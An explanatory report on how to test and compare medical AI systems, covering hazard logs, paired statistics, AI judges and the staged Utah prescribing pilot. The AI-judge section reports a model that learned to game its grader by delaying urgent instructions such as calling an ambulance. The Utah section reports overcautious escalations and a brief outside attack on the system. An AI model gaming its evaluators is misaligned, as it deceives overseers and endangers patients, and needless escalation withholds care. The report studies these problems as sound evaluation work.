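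A medical algorithmic audit searches for failures more actively. The auditors examine individual errors for common causes, compare results between groups of patients, and try inputs that are likely to confuse the system. They need access to the system and detailed data about its use, which developers may not provide. Goodman and Morgan (2026) warn in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* that researchers' access will depend on whether companies choose to share their data. An audit also goes out of date when the model or the patients change.

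Reporting guidelines are checklists for people who publish studies. TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers prediction models, and Wong, Currey and colleagues followed it in their study of Epic's new model. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers the first small studies of AI decision support in real care. CONSORT-AI (2020) covers randomised trials, and its checklist includes the version of the AI, how researchers handled poor-quality inputs, and what errors occurred. These guidelines make weak studies easier to recognise, but a researcher can report every item and still have run a badly designed trial.

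The guidelines also have gaps. DECIDE-AI is for systems that support a human's decision, so it does not fit unsupervised use well. Yang and colleagues recommend that developers of prediction models also trace where each important input comes from and check whether it would exist when the model is used. This check would have exposed the shortcut in Epic's first model.

### A minimum record for unsupervised use

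A clinic considering an unsupervised system needs a short record that draws on these documents. *Expert Consensus Best Practices for the Safe, Ethical, and Effective Design* (Rizzo, Mozgai and colleagues, 2025) recommends several of the record's items for health chatbots, including stated limits, emergency protocols and clear responsibility for what the chatbot tells people. The table fills in such a record for the imaginary service that renews blood-pressure tablets by text chat.

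| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact version | Service 2.3, with the identifiers of its model, instructions, code, drug list and thresholds |
| Operating boundary | Same drug and dose for up to 90 days, with a blood-pressure reading from the past month and kidney and potassium results from the past year |
| Excluded groups | Under-18s, pregnant patients, and people with kidney disease |
| Tested and untested conditions | Tested in English and Spanish at three clinics. Not tested with messages written by a carer |
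| Known failure modes | Each one in the hazard log, with its severity and control |
| Abstention rate | 20% of requests overall, and 35% for patients over 75 |
| Escalation path | Duty pharmacist within four hours, then the duty doctor |
| Monitoring plan | A nightly check for renewals outside the boundary, and a monthly review of sampled cases |
| Stop rule | One renewal without the required blood results suspends the affected drugs |
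| Responsible party | A named person at the company and another at the clinic, both able to switch the service off |

Test results apply only to the version of a system that was tested. *Generative AI and Large Language Models in Rehabilitation* (Cha, 2026) reviewed 43 publications and found that researchers often did not report enough detail for others to repeat their tests. A clinic that knows only a model's brand name can't tell whether a published result applies to the version it is buying.

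A list of untested conditions is probably the most useful item for a clinic deciding whether its patients resemble those in the test, though developers may be reluctant to provide one because it looks like an admission of weakness. If the list includes patients who rely on a carer to type, and a third of a clinic's patients do, the clinic should test that first or keep a clinician involved.

The abstention rate and the escalation path need to be read together. Goodman and Morgan point out that systems with a human on call still depend on the AI to recognise a difficult case and ask for help. They compare the human to a school principal who finds out about trouble only when a student turns up at the office. An abstention rate of 1% might mean that the service gets mostly easy requests, or that it fails to recognise the hard ones. Goodman and Morgan also warn that information can get lost in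 a handover, so the pharmacist should receive the reason for the abstention, any missing results, and the date the patient will run out of tablets.

### One hazard log entry in full

Suppose a patient asks the imaginary service to renew lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug that can raise potassium and sometimes harm the kidneys. Doctors check for both problems with blood tests, but this patient has no result from the past year. The numbers in the entry below are invented and based on an assumed 10,000 requests for lisinopril a year.

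| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Service 2.3 renews lisinopril for a patient with no kidney or potassium result from the past 12 months |
| Causes | The patient had no test, another clinic holds the result, the laboratory connection has failed, or the result has no date. The code blocks potassium above 5.5 mmol/L, but lets a blank through |
| Effect on the patient | High potassium or kidney damage goes unnoticed for up to 90 more days, and could cause a fatal heart rhythm |
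| Severity | Severe |
| Likelihood without controls | 800 requests a year lack a result. If 1% of these patients have dangerously high potassium, the service puts 8 patients a year at risk |
| First control | Code outside the model refuses the renewal unless it finds both results, each with a number, a unit and a date within the past 12 months |
| Second control | The duty pharmacist receives the refused request within four hours, arranges a blood test, and asks the duty doctor whether a short supply is safe |
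| Test of the controls | 600 test requests with results missing in different ways. To pass, the service must renew none and send all 600 to the pharmacist |
| Result | Passed on version 2.3 |
| Remaining risk | Up to 4 unsafe renewals a year, if live requests resemble the test requests |
| Monitoring | A separate program searches every night for renewals without valid results. The expected number is zero |
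| Stop rule | One confirmed case suspends renewals of lisinopril and similar drugs until a corrected version passes the test |
| Responsible party | The clinic's named safety lead, who reviews the entry at every new version |

The estimate of remaining risk uses the rule of three. With no failures in 600 tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/600, or 0.5%, which is 4 of the 800 requests a year. If 1% of those patients have dangerously high potassium, the failures would affect about one such patient in 25 years. But the estimate depends on the testers having thought of the ways results go missing. If a laboratory starts sending its reference limit in place of a pending result, the service may accept it every time. The nightly search should therefore use different code from the first control, and preferably get its data directly from the laboratory, so that the same mistake doesn't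 affect both.

The missing kidney blood test also weakens the service's exclusion of people with kidney disease, because without the test the service can't identify people whose disease is undiagnosed. A developer who treated the exclusion and the test as independent safeguards would overestimate the protection they provide.

Refusing the renewal can also harm patients. If the pharmacist is slow, a patient may run out of tablets and her blood pressure may rise. That hazard should have its own entry that counts the patients who ran out while waiting. Another entry should cover patients who had a normal result ten months ago but have since started a second drug that raises potassium, because the first control would let their renewals through.

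### What makes an entry testable

Critics can reasonably object that safety documents turn into paperwork. A company can fill a hazard log with vague entries, get it signed and change nothing about its product. The log may even make matters worse if a hospital trusts the system more because the log is long.

An entry is testable if someone outside the company could show it is wrong. Suppose the lisinopril entry had read "Risk: incomplete data. Control: the AI follows clinical guidelines. Remaining risk: low." No observation would clearly contradict it. With the full entry, a hospital can send the service a request with no potassium result and see whether it issues the prescription. The full entry specifies the condition, the expected behaviour, the number of failures allowed, and who must act if the test fails.

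The same approach would have worked for ChatGPT Health's helpline banner. A developer could have written that the banner appears whenever a user reports suicidal thoughts with a method in mind, whatever else the message contains. Sixteen messages that included normal blood results would have been enough to disprove that claim.

Testable entries take more work, so a developer should start with the hazards that could kill or permanently injure someone. If a hazard has no test yet, the developer should mark it "untested" in the log instead of "low risk". A clinic can then decide whether to accept the uncertainty, pay for a test, or exclude the patients concerned.

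A log's history is good evidence of whether anyone is using it. Over a year of real use, some tests should fail, some estimated likelihoods should turn out to be wrong, and staff should report hazards that nobody had predicted. If the entries and ratings have not changed since release, the system may be unusually safe, but more likely nobody has been using the log.

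## How to compare medical AI systems fairly

A clinic choosing between two systems may have a good hazard log for each and still not know which would be safer for its patients. Comparing the developers' published accuracy figures rarely settles the question, because the developers have usually tested their systems on different patients, under different rules, and with different definitions of a correct answer.

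### Why published scores can't be ranked

Two retinal screening systems, IDx-DR and Artelus's DRISTi, each have a measured sensitivity of 87.2%, but the two figures are hardly comparable. The IDx-DR figure comes from the US trial by Abràmoff and colleagues. The DRISTi figure comes from *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, in which Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues compared systems on photographs from the English NHS.

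| | IDx-DR | DRISTi |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults at ten US primary care sites, with extra high-risk patients | People aged 12 or over at routine screening in north-east London |
| Disease to detect | More than mild retinopathy | Disease that English rules refer to a specialist, including mild retinopathy with damage at the centre of the retina |
| Correct answer | A reading centre's verdict, from better photographs and retinal scans | NHS graders' final verdict on the same photographs |
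| Photographs the software can't assess | Left out of the sensitivity | Counted as positive |

Nobody can tell from these figures which system is better. DRISTi might have scored well above or well below 87.2% in the US trial.

Results also depend on a system's threshold and version. A more cautious setting catches more disease but raises more false alarms, and six of the eight systems that Rudnicka and colleagues tested had a second approved setting. After an update, DERM caught fewer of the lesions that needed referral.

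The software around a language model can matter more than the model itself. In Epstein's test of Australian clinical rules, 684 of the 765 wrong answers that he analysed became correct once he supplied the text of the rule. A product that looks up current rules could therefore do better than one that uses a stronger model without looking them up.

Some published figures can't yet be compared with those of other systems. In *KnowBench*, Kang and Zhang (2026) report that clinicians kept 97.99% of the text in more than a million notes drafted by software from Knowtex, the company they work for. They acknowledge that a clinician may accept a note that is wrong. They also withhold how many drafts clinicians never signed and how much of each final note the software wrote. If a competitor reported 98.5%, hospitals couldn't tell from the two figures whose notes were better.

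### A protocol for a fair comparison

Suppose a screening programme wants software to clear normal retinal photographs without a human grader, and three companies offer it. The programme could compare the three products fairly as follows.

1. State the decision that the comparison will inform. If the programme has to buy one of the products, it needs to know which is best. If it could also keep its graders, it needs a minimum standard, which all three products may fail.
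2. Fix the intended use and the comparator. The comparator should include current care, meaning the graders with their actual errors and delays, because the best of three products may still be worse than what patients have now. (Graders who use AI are a separate comparator, since they may do better or worse than AI alone.)
3. Lock every version, including its thresholds, instructions and outside tools. The researchers should run the software themselves, so that nobody can adjust it during the test.
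4. Run every system on the same cases, which no developer has seen. These should be consecutive patients, blurred photographs included. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* describes a test of software for detecting bleeding in the brain, in which the researchers gave the scans to the vendors and collected the output. That arrangement relies on the vendors' honesty.
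5. Set the outcomes, margins and subgroups before seeing any results. Epstein planned to ask whether the leading model exceeded 90% accuracy, then raised the bar to 95% after seeing some scores. He disclosed the change, and it made no difference, because the leader's confidence interval includes both values. A company with a product to sell might move the bar in a more convenient direction.
6. Blind the people who judge the outputs, both to the name of the system and to one another's verdicts.
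7. Count abstentions and failures to run. Epstein left out one model because its provider rejected every request, and another because many of its replies were empty. This is reasonable in a test of knowledge, but a patient who gets an empty reply has received no care.
8. Report severe errors separately from minor ones, as numbers as well as percentages. Few comparisons have enough cases to exclude rare serious harm, so systems with no severe errors in the test are not necessarily equally safe.
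9. Publish the uncertainty of each result, the name of every system, the companies that declined to take part, and the interests of everyone involved. Two of the three vendors in the brain-scan study asked for anonymity, which makes its results much less useful to a hospital choosing between them.

### Paired analysis

If two systems assess the same patients, researchers can look at the patients on whom the systems disagree.

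| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 930 | 25 |
| A wrong | 10 | 35 |

A is right for 955 patients and B for 940, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results, uses only the 35 patients for whom one system is right and the other wrong. A is right for 25 of them and B for 10. If the systems were equally accurate, A and B would be equally likely to be right for each of these patients, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only 1.7% of the time.

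With larger numbers, researchers can use a simple formula:

(25 − 10)² ÷ (25 + 10) ≈ 6.4

A result above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, so A is probably more accurate on patients like these. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.3 to 2.7 points. If A and B had assessed separate groups of 1,000 people, the same scores would have given an interval from −0.5 to 3.5 points, and the researchers couldn't have told which was better. Some of that uncertainty would have come from the possibility that one group had harder cases.

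McNemar's test doesn't account for how serious each error is, so system A could still be more dangerous than system B if A's ten errors were missed cancers and B's 25 were needless referrals.

### Non-inferiority

A programme that would accept slightly more errors in return for faster results or a lower cost needs a non-inferiority test. This test checks whether a system is worse than its comparator by no more than a margin fixed in advance.

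Suppose 1,500 people have eye disease. Human graders catch 1,350 of them (90%) and the software catches 1,335 (89%). The programme has set a non-inferiority margin of 3 percentage points. The graders miss 60 people whom the software catches, the software misses 75 whom the graders catch, and both miss another 90. The 95% confidence interval for the software's sensitivity minus the graders' runs from −2.5 to +0.5 percentage points. The whole interval is above −3, so the software is non-inferior.

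With a quarter as many patients and the same percentages, the interval would run from about −4 to +2 points. The programme could truthfully report "no significant difference", but the study would not show non-inferiority, because the software might still be 4 points worse. A developer who treats "no significant difference" as proof of equality therefore benefits from running a small study.

Choosing the margin means judging what is acceptable for patients, rather than following a statistical convention. Here, a margin of 3 points means accepting up to 30 more missed cases for every 1,000 people with disease. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* (2025) compared software for reading prostate scans with radiologists, and treated a 10% difference in performance as acceptable. The software met this margin, with an area under the curve of 0.91 against 0.95 for the radiologists. A 10% margin may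 be reasonable if a radiologist still reads every scan, but it seems much too generous for a system that would clear patients on its own.

The comparator should also stay fixed. If each new product only has to be within 3 points of the previous one, the third could be 9 points worse than the graders the first one replaced.

### When one system abstains more often

Systems that abstain from some cases are especially hard to compare because a developer can report a lower error rate by having the system decide fewer cases. A fair comparison has to follow every patient, including those the system refers to a clinician.

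Suppose 1,000 patients arrive. System A decides 950 cases with a 2% error rate and refers the other 50. System B decides 700 cases with a 1% error rate and refers the other 300.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions by the system | 19 | 7 |
| Clinicians' errors, if they are wrong on 5% of referrals | 2.5 | 15 |
| Total errors | 21.5 | 22 |
| Clinicians' errors, if they are wrong on 2% of referrals | 1 | 6 |
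| Total errors | 20 | 13 |

B's own error rate is half of A's, but B refers 250 more cases to clinicians, who also make errors. If clinicians err on 2% of referrals, B is clearly safer. If they err on 5%, the two services are almost equal. The totals are the same at 4.8%, because clinicians then make 12 errors on the extra referrals, which cancel out B's 12 fewer errors.

The clinicians' usual error rate is a poor guide for this calculation because referred cases are usually harder than average. The rate may also differ between the systems, since A's 50 referrals may be the most difficult patients, while B's 300 probably include many ordinary cases. If clinicians were wrong on 10% of A's referrals and 4% of B's, the total errors would be 24 for A and 19 for B. These rates can only be measured by having clinicians decide the referred cases as part of the comparison.

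B also takes six times as much of the clinicians' time. At the 2% rate, it prevents seven errors for 250 additional referrals, or about one for every 36. This may be a good use of a clinician's time in a well-staffed hospital. In a town with one doctor, most of the 300 referred patients might wait months, and the calculation would have to include the harm from waiting.

### Retinal screening on US veterans

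Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) published one of the earliest large comparisons of this kind, *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study of Seven Automated Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy*. They tested seven algorithms on 311,604 retinal images from 23,724 veterans screened in Seattle and Atlanta between 2006 and 2018. Each company sent locked software on a workstation, which the researchers ran without an internet connection.

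Every algorithm already had regulatory approval or was in clinical use somewhere. But their sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%, and their specificity from 60% to 84%, when compared with the original human graders.

Those graders could have been wrong, so specialists who hadn't seen the original verdicts regraded 735 screening visits. On these visits, the original graders had a sensitivity of 82%. Two algorithms reached 93%, but with more false alarms. Another had the highest specificity (90%), which would appeal to a clinic worried about needless referrals. But it caught only 74% of patients with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form of the disease, while the original graders caught every one.

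Clinic practices also affected the results. Atlanta's staff routinely widened patients' pupils with eye drops and Seattle's did not, and graders found 16% of visits ungradable in Seattle and 2.5% in Atlanta. Even with the same locked algorithm, a patient whom the software cleared was more likely to be free of disease in Atlanta than in Seattle, although differences between the patients could also explain part of the gap.

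The results are now mainly of historical interest. They could not have helped a clinic choose a product even in 2021, because Lee and colleagues had agreed to identify the algorithms only by letter.

### Retinal screening in the NHS

Rudnicka and colleagues ran a much larger comparison of eight systems and named each one. They used 1.2 million images from 202,886 consecutive screening visits in north-east London in 2021 and 2022. None of the systems had been trained on these images, and the vendors could not see the human grades. The researchers reported no commercial interest in any of the systems.

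To assess fairness, the researchers wanted to measure each system's sensitivity for proliferative retinopathy about equally precisely in White, Black and south Asian patients. Because this form of the disease is rare, they calculated that they would need a sample of about 200,000 visits.

The table gives sensitivity for disease that needs referral. In the third column, a system must also flag photographs that human graders found ungradable.

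| System | Sensitivity | Sensitivity with ungradable cases | False alarms among patients who needed no referral | Visits sent to a human grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 95.9% | 69.5% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 97.8% | 39.8% | 48.5% |
| Eyecheckup AI | 95.8% | 92.3% | 60.1% | 64.9% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 83.5% | 25.5% | 34.1% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 83.0% | 44.0% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 80.3% | 19.1% | 28.3% |
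| MONA | 84.2% | 75.2% | 13.5% | 22.8% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 78.5% | 24.6% | 32.7% |

EyeArt caught more disease than Eyecheckup AI and raised fewer false alarms, so a programme with similar patients has little reason to prefer Eyecheckup AI on accuracy. But which system ranks first depends on whether ungradable photographs are counted. NEC leads if they are excluded, and EyeArt leads if they are included. Including them is safer when no human will look at the photographs.

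NEC and MONA can't be ranked without deciding how much a missed case matters. In 1,000 visits, NEC would miss about 2 people who needed referral and MONA about 19. NEC would also send 507 more visits to human graders than MONA, or about 29 for each extra person found. Most of the people MONA missed had mild retinopathy with damage at the centre of the retina. The gap was much smaller for proliferative retinopathy, where NEC caught 99.5% of cases and MONA 96.8%. Even so, among the 1,978 visits by people with this form, NEC missed about 10 cases and MONA about 63.

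The results also depended on the rest of the screening process. When the researchers added a rule that anyone with poor eyesight must go to a grader, the lowest sensitivity rose from 84% to 87%, so a programme could get some of the benefit of better software by testing people's eyesight.

Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that all eight systems did at least as well as the NHS's first-line graders at detecting the more serious disease. This is mostly fair, but a positive result from the software meant only that it had found some sign of disease or couldn't assess the photograph, not that the patient needed referral. The graders marked 95.8% of patients with proliferative retinopathy as needing referral, but noticed at least some retinopathy in 98.4%, which is arguably the better figure for comparison. Only NEC, EyeArt and DRISTi exceeded it. However, the graders had an advantage because their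 own verdicts helped determine the correct answer.

The researchers invited 25 companies, and eight took part. Lee and colleagues had invited 23, and five took part. The maker of IDx-DR was invited to both studies but was in neither final group. Companies may have declined for practical reasons, but Rudnicka and colleagues suggest some may have feared poor results. If so, the average product on the market is worse than the average in the table.

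### Seven products for lung cancer

A comparison published in *Radiology* in May 2026 found an even wider spread. Ahmed Maiter and colleagues ran seven commercial products on chest X-rays from 5,235 patients, and sensitivity for lung cancer ranged from 20.8% to 77.8%, according to Hall's *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals ‘Significant Variability’ with AI CXR Software* (2026). *Study Highlights Variability in AI Software for Lung Cancer Detection* (Applied Radiation Oncology, 2026) reports that all seven had a CE mark and that one was ChestEye, from the company that makes ChestLink.

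Only 1.4% of the patients had cancer. The percentages are consistent with a total of 72 cancers, of which the least sensitive product flagged 15 and the most sensitive flagged 56. That difference is far too large to be due to chance. But with so few cancers, the 95% confidence interval for the highest sensitivity runs from about 67% to 86%, so products near the top may be hard to rank.

Some products found more cancers than the radiologists did, but often raised many more false alarms. EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models* adds that the products often flagged different patients. A hospital that replaced one product with another of similar sensitivity could therefore miss cancers that the old one would have caught.

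Measured accuracy can depend more on the reference standard than on the product being tested. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* compared two products on 1,707 X-rays, using CT scans as the reference standard. The scans showed 3,573 abnormalities, but radiologists could see only 1,981 of them on the X-rays. The researchers measured sensitivity on those 1,981, which is fair if the software is meant to replace a radiologist reading X-rays. Including the other abnormalities would probably have lowered both products' scores considerably. One product was more sensitive for fractures, nodules and fluid around the lungs, and the other was more specific, so the better choice depends on which errors a hospital most wants to avoid.

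### What HealthBench and MedHELM can rank

Language models are easier to compare than medical devices because researchers can send the same questions to many models within days. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations. MedHELM, developed at Stanford, combines dozens of tests of tasks such as writing notes and answering patients' questions.

These benchmarks can rank models on the same questions under the same marking scheme, which is useful for drawing up a shortlist. They can't rank finished products, which add their own instructions, records and safety checks to a model. They also can't show which service would renew prescriptions more safely, because neither benchmark follows a patient whose tablets a model has renewed. (OpenAI's own models compete on HealthBench, which is a further reason to want independent tests.)

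A model's overall rank may also be a poor guide to its performance on a particular task. In Li and colleagues' heart-care benchmark, GPT-5.4 came first overall with 62.6 points, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 60.0 and Qwen 3.6 27B with 59.7. But Qwen led on four of the 13 tasks, so a hospital that needed software for one of those four might choose badly if it picked GPT-5.4.

MedHELM reports how often each model beats the others. This avoids averaging scores on different scales but ignores how large each win is. Suppose one model beats another by one point on nine tests and loses by 30 points on the tenth, which covers emergencies. The first model wins 90% of the comparisons, but few clinics should prefer it for unsupervised use.

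Small differences in a league table may be due to chance. Epstein tested 28 models, which gives 378 pairs to compare. At the usual 5% level, about 19 pairs would differ significantly by chance even if all the models were equal, so he applied a stricter level to McNemar's test. Only 154 pairs differed significantly at that level. Among the models he tested in the same way, the top five did not differ significantly from one another, although their scores ran from 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra Pro to 82.2% for Claude Fable 5. With 137 questions and such a strict test, a real difference of 10 points could easily go undetected, so the five may not be equally good.

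### When an AI judge does the marking

Doctors can't read thousands of long answers every time a company releases a new model, so HealthBench and MedHELM rely on AI judges, language models that grade other models' answers. Epstein avoided AI judges by asking only questions with one short, checkable answer, but most clinical writing has no single correct version.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) reviews how these judges go wrong. The most worrying weakness is that they miss omissions. In one experiment it cites, researchers removed a fact from a clinical note, and eight judge designs did little better than chance at telling the incomplete note from the original. The judges were good at detecting added or altered facts. Telling them to check for completeness hardly helped, and detection of omissions partly recovered only when they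 checked every fact in the conversation against the note.

Overlooking omissions could seriously distort a ranking of medical systems, because omissions made up most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in AI care plans. A judge may then rank a system that doesn't tell a patient when to seek emergency care above one that words the warning clumsily.

Results also depend on the judge and its instructions. In an audit of three commercial note-writing products, the share of suspected errors that a judge confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0% when the researchers changed only its instructions. In another study, replacing an expert panel with a judge changed which of two texts was judged better in 41.7% of comparisons.

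Using several judges, as MedHELM does, may not help much. In an evaluation of software for children's care, panels of judges agreed with physicians no better than the best single judge, and the judges agreed with one another more than with the physicians.

Developers often defend a judge by reporting how often it agrees with clinicians. Abou Mrad and colleagues use an invented example to explain why this can mislead. A judge marks 100 notes as safe or unsafe and agrees with clinicians on 90 of them.

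| | Unsafe notes are common | Unsafe notes are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe notes | 50 | 5 |
| Unsafe notes the judge catches | 45 | 0 |
| Safe notes the judge wrongly fails | 5 | 5 |
| Agreement with clinicians | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 0% |

In the right-hand column, the judge misses every unsafe note but still agrees with clinicians 90% of the time. This column is more relevant because serious errors should be rare in any system close to unsupervised use. A similar problem occurred in the actual evaluation of software for children's care, where judges passed between 89% and 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

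Rankings become still less reliable when developers use a judge's scores to improve their systems, because training then favours whatever the judge rewards, including its mistakes. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which a model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as to call an ambulance, and to make up the lost points with extra advice. The model did worse than before on physicians' criteria that had not been used in its training. The same problem can arise without retraining, because a developer who tries 50 sets of instructions and keeps the highest-scoring one is also selecting for what the judge rewards.

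The evidence is still at an early stage, and nearly a third of the works that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite are preprints. One of the paper's authors also co-founded a company that works on clinical AI autonomy. But some judges have done well, including the one in Wu and colleagues' study, so it makes sense to test each judge rather than abandon them all.

For a ranking, this means publishing how many unsafe answers the judge missed on each criterion, and having clinicians read a random sample of the answers it passed. If a developer has used a judge to choose a new version, Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend comparing the new and old versions on sealed cases, with independent assessors who know neither the judge's scores nor which version wrote each answer. These checks are not yet routine. A review of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges found that 13 had no expert validation.

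### Results that arrive too late

Developers can fairly object that independent comparisons are out of date by the time they are published. Rudnicka and colleagues gave companies 15 months to submit their software and published the results in 2025, using images from 2021 and 2022. Companies may have released several new versions by then. Language models change even faster. Epstein added 18 models to his first ten within about three months.

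An old evaluation result still applies to anyone using the version that was tested, and many people were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis model. But if a product has been updated, a score for version 2, whether good or bad, isn't good evidence about version 4.

Much of the delay comes from work that researchers need to do only once, such as collecting images, grading them and agreeing terms with companies. They can then run each new version of the software on the same test cases. Project AIR, a Dutch-led programme, tests commercial radiology software this way. Oxipit, whose own product did well in it, says the organisers keep the images confidential so that they can repeat the test for new products and updates. The London researchers want to build a national service that would host NHS-approved algorithms and analyse images from every screening centre, according to Ophthalmology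 Breaking News' *First-of-Its-Kind Platform Evaluates AI Fairness and Accuracy in Diabetic Eye Disease Screening*. Such a service could also compare each update with its predecessor on the same patients.

A fixed test set becomes less useful over time, even if the images never leak. If a company submits 20 versions and learns each score, it can keep the one that happens to suit those cases. The organisers need to limit how often companies can submit and how much they learn from each result, and to add new patients regularly. Testing on new patients would also show whether performance had changed as cameras and clinical practice changed.

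Faster testing won't help if companies don't take part. According to *AI outperforms human readers in detecting lung nodules on X-rays*, the Project AIR researchers suggest that radiology departments may one day require vendors to join such comparisons. That requirement would probably do more than any improvement in statistical method, because at present a company with a weak product can decline and continue to advertise its own figures.

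## Releasing autonomy in stages: the Utah prescribing pilots

The developer's fifth premise is that the deployed system is the same one that was tested, and will stay the same. Locking the version makes this true on the day of release, but companies later replace models, add drugs and adjust thresholds. Even a locked system will be used for new patients and under new guidelines. No earlier evaluation can rule out such changes, so somebody has to keep checking the system while patients use it.

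Staged release makes this checking part of the launch. A clinician approves every decision at first, and the system gains independence in steps if its results meet criteria set in advance. A fault can therefore affect only a few patients while little is known about the system. The table shows possible stages for the imaginary service that renews prescriptions for blood-pressure tablets.

| Stage | Who checks | Move up if | Step back if |
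|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | A clinician, before each decision takes effect | No serious error in 3,000 decisions, and three months' follow-up shows no excess harm | Not applicable |
| Review afterwards | A clinician, within a day of each decision | The same result in another 3,000 decisions | One serious error |
| Sampled review | A clinician, for some decisions each week | A year without a serious error | One serious error, or a worsening trend |
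| Monitoring | Staff who track patients' outcomes and investigate alarms | Not applicable | An alarm that nobody can explain |

The system becomes unsupervised at the second stage, although clinicians do as much work as before.

### Doctronic's agreement with Utah

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a rule only if the agency that enforces it agrees. For Doctronic, that agency was the state's Division of Professional Licensing. The office, the division and Doctronic had all signed a contract by 24 October 2025. This contract, the *Doctronic Final Agreement* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), lets the AI authorise prescription renewals for Utah residents for 12 months. The state suspended some licensing and conduct rules and relaxed its telehealth rules. For example, the AI does not have to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient.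 These changes apply only to renewals that follow Doctronic's own proposal, which is Schedule B of the agreement.

The original list had 192 drugs, which the AI could renew for 30, 60 or 90 days. According to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, the company's clinical team developed the list and independent pharmacists reviewed it before the state approved it. The list included several drugs that call for caution, such as the blood thinner rivaroxaban, the steroid prednisone and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

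A patient proves their identity through an outside service, then photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name and reads the drug and dose. It checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, and sends the case to a physician if it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose. Next, the AI asks the patient what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and blood tests. If it approves the renewal, the pharmacist can see that the decision came from an AI.

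These checks protect well against fraud and mix-ups. They reveal less about the patient's current health, because neither a pill bottle nor a record of past prescriptions shows whether someone's kidneys are failing.

The AI must escalate cases that are complex or contradictory, or that suggest a complication from the drug. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to one of Doctronic's physicians.

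### Three phases without numerical thresholds

Schedule B sets out three phases of review.

| Phase | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review |

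*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review), citing Politico, described the first phase as 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The list has nine classes, so that would make 2,250 prescriptions, but the agreement requires only 250 patients in total. One class contains five drugs that prevent blood clots. If patients requested all 192 drugs equally often, only six or seven of the first 250 patients would ask for one of those five.

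The agreement lists the measures for each phase but sets no pass marks. The measures include how often physicians agree with the AI, how many prescriptions reach the pharmacy, and later how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician. Without pass marks, it is unclear whether physicians agreeing with the AI 85% of the time would be enough to start Phase Two.

Utah set clearer terms for Legion, another company with a prescribing pilot. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion needs over 98% agreement in its first 250 requests and over 99% in the next 1,000. These terms are still not very strict, since a system with a true agreement rate of 97% would pass the first test about one time in eight. But fixing a threshold in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that its result was good enough.

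### The first results

Utah released results after about five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the other 9%. They judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

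| Outcome | Share of all requests |
|---|---|
| AI and physician both favour renewal | 65.5% |
| AI would renew, physician wants more information | 6.5% |
| AI escalates, physician agrees | 19.3% |
| AI escalates, physician thinks this overcautious | 8.7% |

The second row matters most for safety because, if the AI had been working alone, about one request in 15 would have led to a prescription that a physician was not yet ready to approve. Most of these renewals might have been harmless. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the state had received no reports of a serious safety incident, and that Doctronic's ratings of the disagreements ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found potential weaknesses, but the state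 thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

The precision of the 91% agreement rate depends on the number of cases. If the results covered 250 requests, the AI would have recommended 180 renewals and physicians would have questioned about 16 of them. The true rate could then plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 94%. Even 94% would fall short of Legion's first threshold, though the two pilots may count agreement differently.

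The state welcomed the overcaution and wrote that "we aren't rushing" to reduce it. This is sensible, but reducing it later would change the system that the physicians had reviewed. A version that escalated 20% of requests instead of 28% would be making its own decisions on requests that the reviewed version had escalated.

According to The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, a summary of an Associated Press report, doctors were still checking every decision in July, though Doctronic was preparing to remove them. The checks were still in place when Origo reported on the pilot in October, although many headlines had announced that AI was already renewing prescriptions without a doctor. The agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months. Without it, the pilot would end in late October 2026, probably before the AI had renewed any prescription on its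 own.

There is still little independent evidence. The Next Web's *Utah let an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor* reported in July that Doctronic planned peer-reviewed studies for later in the year. In October, Utah announced outside evaluators for its healthcare pilots (Stevens 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The evaluators will be most useful if they can choose which cases to examine and contact the patients directly.

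### The dispute with the Medical Licensing Board

The Utah Medical Licensing Board objected to how the state had approved the pilot as well as to the medical risk. The board learned of the agreement only after the system was live. In a letter of 20 April 2026, which 11 of its 14 members signed, it called for medical professionals to review every such proposal beforehand.

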